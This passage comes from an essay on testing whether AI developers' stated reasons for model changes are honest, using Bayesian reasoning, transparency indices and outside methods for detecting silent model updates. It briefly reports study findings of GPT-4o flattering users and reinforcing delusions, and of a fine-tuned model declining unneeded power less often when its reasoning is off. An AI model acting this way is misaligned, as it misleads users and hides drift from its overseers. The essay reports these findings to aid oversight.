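A good test looks for something that would be likely if the stated reason were operative and unlikely if the suspected incentive were. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the amount by which such a finding should change someone's mind:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the stated reason is operative ÷ chance of the evidence if it is a pretext).

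The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. If it equals one, the evidence is worthless, however impressive it looks.

The company said it shortened its chatbot's answers because users prefer short ones. Suppose an outsider thinks this is as likely to be the real reason as a pretext for saving money, so the odds are 1 to 1. After complaints, the company publishes a polished postmortem. An honest company might do that 90% of the time and a dishonest one 85%. The rates are close because both have communications departments. The postmortem therefore multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06, which raises the outsider's confidence in the stated reason from 50% to 51%.

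Suppose the postmortem also reveals that the company's own testers had warned that the short answers left out important facts. Assume an honest company would volunteer this 30% of the time, and one with a motive to hide only 5% of the time, because it doesn't want anyone looking closely at how it made the decision. The ratio is 6, so the admission raises confidence from 50% to 86%. Without the admission, confidence falls only to 42%, since most honest companies wouldn't have made one either.

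The admission is evidence this strong only while making it is damaging to the company. If companies learn that readers trust a postmortem more when it contains an admission, those with something to hide will start adding minor ones. If they did so 25% of the time, the ratio would drop from 6 to 1.2.

An admission also supports some claims more than others. OpenAI's disclosure that it had overruled its testers makes it more likely that the company described the launch honestly. It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI didn't launch the update to increase daily use, because a company with that motive would have overruled the same testers.

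A company's actions can reveal more about its reasons than anything it publishes. If trials showed that programmers prefer long answers, and the company gave them long answers at its own expense, saving money would be an unlikely motive. OpenAI's router was a useful case for the same reason, because the company would be expected to treat customers on expensive plans one way if it wanted to maximize choice and another way if it wanted to cut costs.

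Someone with several pieces of evidence can multiply their ratios only if the pieces are independent. The newspapers' sources and OpenAI's postmortem on the GPT-4o update are not independent, because both drew on the same internal review.

Nobody can measure these percentages for a real company. The exercise is still useful because it makes a critic estimate how often an honest company would have done the same thing.

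### What developers let outsiders verify

Testing a developer's stated reason for a change requires knowing what changed and when. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers on how much of this they disclose, using 29 questions on subjects such as version names, changelogs, safety tests and the retirement of old models. The average was 16.4 points out of a possible 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI earned the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8. Cohere could earn only 35 points because it has no comparable consumer chatbot, but it got the highest share of its available points, 62.9%. However, its terms of use explicitly forbid customers from benchmarking its models.

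One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the more than 270 evidence entries supported the scores.

The study's most important result is that none of the nine developers gives outsiders a way to match the model it serves to the model it evaluated. Seven publish numerical safety results. But OpenAI, for example, reported its GPT-5 results under the names "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", while programmers use dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". OpenAI did not say which dated version produced the results.

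Anthropic came closest, because it names a fixed version that programmers can request and reported that it ran its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 on the final release. Customers still have to trust that Anthropic is giving them that version.

The gap is technically avoidable. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each deployment with a hash, a code computed from the deployment's contents. Anyone who recorded the hash when testing a model can later check whether Replicate is still serving exactly the same version.

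Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score is not evidence of misconduct. A high score is also not evidence that a developer is candid about its motives, because none of the 29 questions covers whether it explains why it made a change.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a broader survey, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure, from training data to whistleblower protection. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. That drop overstates any increase in secrecy, because the researchers kept only nine of the indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. Some disclosure did decline, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

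IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose almost everything on the list. But IBM estimated that its model cost only about $10 million to build, so the company probably had less to protect than OpenAI or Google. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from an excellent one.

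All 13 companies published a change log, but at least six disclosed no system for numbering and retiring versions. Only IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs revealed how they organize the teams that build and release their main model. This information would help establish who had the authority to stop a change, a question that came up repeatedly in the cases.

Ferrario and Hatherley warn that more disclosure doesn't always leave people better informed, because announcing every change would bury the important ones. They propose setting thresholds in advance, so that users hear about a change only if it could affect how much they should rely on the system.

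Abraham and Bucknall similarly propose requiring developers to repeat their safety evaluations after a large shift in a model's abilities or refusals, update their documentation after a smaller drift in behavior, and log any change to a component such as the system prompt. They acknowledge that developers might keep a model's answers to the test questions steady while its other behavior changed.

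### Detecting changes from outside

Outsiders can also look for unannounced changes. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and some services report the highest of these probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) used them to monitor 189 endpoints, the addresses where companies serve particular models to other software. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and asked for one token back.

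The probabilities vary even when nothing has changed, so the researchers averaged each token's log probability over 24 readings, compared it with the average over the next 24, and flagged a change only if the difference was far outside the endpoint's normal variation. They found 37 suspected changes. At the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1, checking one endpoint every hour would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for an older method that compares longer answers.

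Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models whose files anyone can download. The researchers found one change at xAI's 14 endpoints and none at OpenAI's 19, but these endpoints serve programmers, so the result is weak evidence about ChatGPT. The method also works only on services that report probabilities. Of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% reported them.

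*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that works on the text alone. It searches for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first tokens. With the randomness setting at its minimum, even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so a prompt that used to produce both tokens starts producing only one. The researchers watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. The hosting company Together AI confirmed one of these changes in its public changelog, saying it had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one.

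These methods can detect a change, but they can't tell whether it came from a new model or new hardware, and companies rarely help. When the researchers behind the probability method asked about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. A check of the first token could also miss a change that only makes answers end sooner, such as the one made by the company that shortened its chatbot's answers.

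Measuring how a model's behavior has changed takes many more questions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, first gave a model the same questions twice to see how far the results differ when nothing has changed. He then calculated the smallest shift that his tests would detect 80% of the time. With 30 questions, each in six wordings, that shift ranged from about 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and the subject. With 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving the detectable shift takes four times as many questions.

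OpenAI's own score for answers about self-harm fell by 6.6 points between one default model and the next in August 2026. An outsider using a test the size of Kaplan's set of harmful requests could easily have missed a drop that small.

Kaplan also found that reasoning can hide a change. He trained a small model on medical advice, 75% of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, both were about equally likely to turn down extra power or resources they didn't need. With reasoning switched off, the model trained on mostly harmful advice turned them down 30 percentage points less often. Anyone comparing a model before and after an update therefore has to keep the reasoning setting the same. This is difficult when the developer has also changed that setting, as Anthropic did in Claude Code.

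Results can also depend on whether outsiders test a model in the app or through the API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports on 56 long conversations with ChatGPT, half in the app and half through the API, in which another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In the app, GPT-4o flattered users, reinforced delusions and otherwise behaved badly about three times as much as GPT-5, after weighting for severity. This independently supports OpenAI's claim that the newer model was less sycophantic. But GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as in the app, and one API model's behavior reversed completely within two months under the same name. Automated tests through an API may therefore not match what ordinary users see.

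Checks are most conclusive when outsiders can compare a model with a trusted copy, as they often can when companies resell access to other developers' models. *KBF* (2026) describes a method that asks about obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. It caught all 155 substitutions in a controlled trial and found that 7 of 28 services on the market were inconsistent with the model they were supposed to provide. An earlier audit, cited in *One Token Is Enough* (2026), found that a third of the Llama endpoints it tested deviated from Meta's official version. If a developer changes its own closed model, however, outsiders can compare it only with their record of its past answers.

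### Why behavior rarely reveals a motive

A change in test results does not by itself establish the cause. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment on a date-stamped version of GPT-4o that was supposed to stay fixed. A measure that had averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight runs in June, and the researchers call a silent update "the only plausible explanation". Something had evidently changed, but it may not have been the model. A fault in processing the answers might also produce an exact zero every time, although the researchers had verified their procedure and the model's name.

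*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a similar result more cautiously. Between June and August, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the same name but went from 279 characters of reasoning to none when set to low effort. One bias in its moral judgments roughly halved, while another stayed the same to three decimal places. The paper attributes the differences to the passage of time and offers no further explanation. Less reasoning saves time and money for both customers and Anthropic, so this finding is consistent with every motive suggested for the changes to Claude Code.

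Improvements are equally ambiguous. In *DelusionEval* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 70.0 for discouraging self-harm, compared with 30.0 for GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37.4, so general progress in AI probably doesn't account for the whole gain. OpenAI seems to have worked on the problem, but the scores can't show whether it did so because of its postmortem, ethical concerns or the lawsuits.

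Even a good test can fail to detect mixed motives. Suppose the outsider in the earlier example considers three equally likely possibilities: the company shortened its answers for users' sake, to save money, or for both reasons. The company has a 30% chance of making the embarrassing admission if users' preference was at least part of the reason, and a 5% chance if it played no part. After the admission, the chance that money was the only reason drops from 33% to 8%, and the other two possibilities rise to 46% each. The test makes a pure pretext unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the company left out that it also wanted to save money.

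The cases are also a poor guide to how often developers mislead people, because each became known through a scandal, a leak, a lawsuit or a broken promise. If 100 of 1,000 explanations were false, and reporters investigated 30 of those but only 18 of the 900 true ones, 63% of the explanations they investigated would be false, compared with 10% of all explanations. The cases can also understate how often developers mislead people, because nobody thinks to investigate the most successful pretexts.

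Suspicion can also become impossible to disprove, because a determined critic can treat an admission as damage control, silence as concealment and a denial as a lie. Under Bayes' rule, these responses cannot all be evidence that the stated reason is a pretext. If an admission would make a pretext more likely, the absence of one must make it less likely, at least slightly.

The best protection is to write down in advance what would count against the suspicion. Someone who thinks Anthropic lowered Claude Code's effort to save money could write that an internal proposal discussing only waiting times would change their mind. If no document or behavior could change their mind, they aren't testing Anthropic's explanation.

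### Records that would help

The most useful disclosure a developer could make is a dated record of each important decision, written at the time. It would include who proposed the change and when, what the alternatives were, how staff expected the change to affect costs and use, and who approved it. Dates matter, as they did in the census case, because a reason that appears in the record only after the decision can't have led to it.

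Results from A/B tests would be nearly as useful, provided the company published all the measures it looked at, including costs and return visits. For the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI could publish how each candidate version did on users' ratings and on daily use. OpenAI's explanation would look much more credible if the version it launched was well ahead on ratings and level with the others on daily use, and much less credible if that version was ahead only on daily use. If it led on both, outsiders would need to know which measure the company had chosen beforehand to decide by.

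Some smaller disclosures would make it easier to work out what happened. A developer could publish each system prompt automatically when it goes into use, attach an exact version name to every answer, and report how many tokens the model used for reasoning.

Companies can object that they change their models constantly and that a full record of every adjustment would delay urgent fixes. Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to resist their proposal because it would be expensive to follow, expose them to audits and limit their flexibility. Abraham and Bucknall reply that makers of aircraft, drugs and medical devices already work under rules for disclosing changes. Thresholds would also limit the number of records, and a large company probably has most of the material already, in its launch approvals and test results.

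The secrecy objection is stronger. Competitors would learn what works from test results, and people would use details of safeguards to get around them. Developers do guard against rivals' scrutiny. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall therefore want legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or oversight.

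A company could also prove that it had made a record without publishing it, by publishing only a hash of the document on the day of the decision. The hash would reveal nothing about the contents, but an auditor or court that later obtained the document could hash it again and compare the result with the published one. Changing even one word would produce a different hash. This would stop a company from rewriting its reasons after a scandal, though it could still have written false reasons at the start.

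The remaining objection, defensive writing, is the hardest to answer. Employees who expect outsiders to read their records will write them for the lawyers, much as the French immigration judges wrote for the appeals court, and may discuss anything awkward by phone. Honest and dishonest companies would then produce equally polished decision records, so the likelihood ratio would be close to one. Test results are less vulnerable, because a company that falsified them would mislead its own managers about how the product was doing. If a developer agreed to release only one kind of record, outsiders should probably ask for the test results its managers saw before the launch rather than the written justification.
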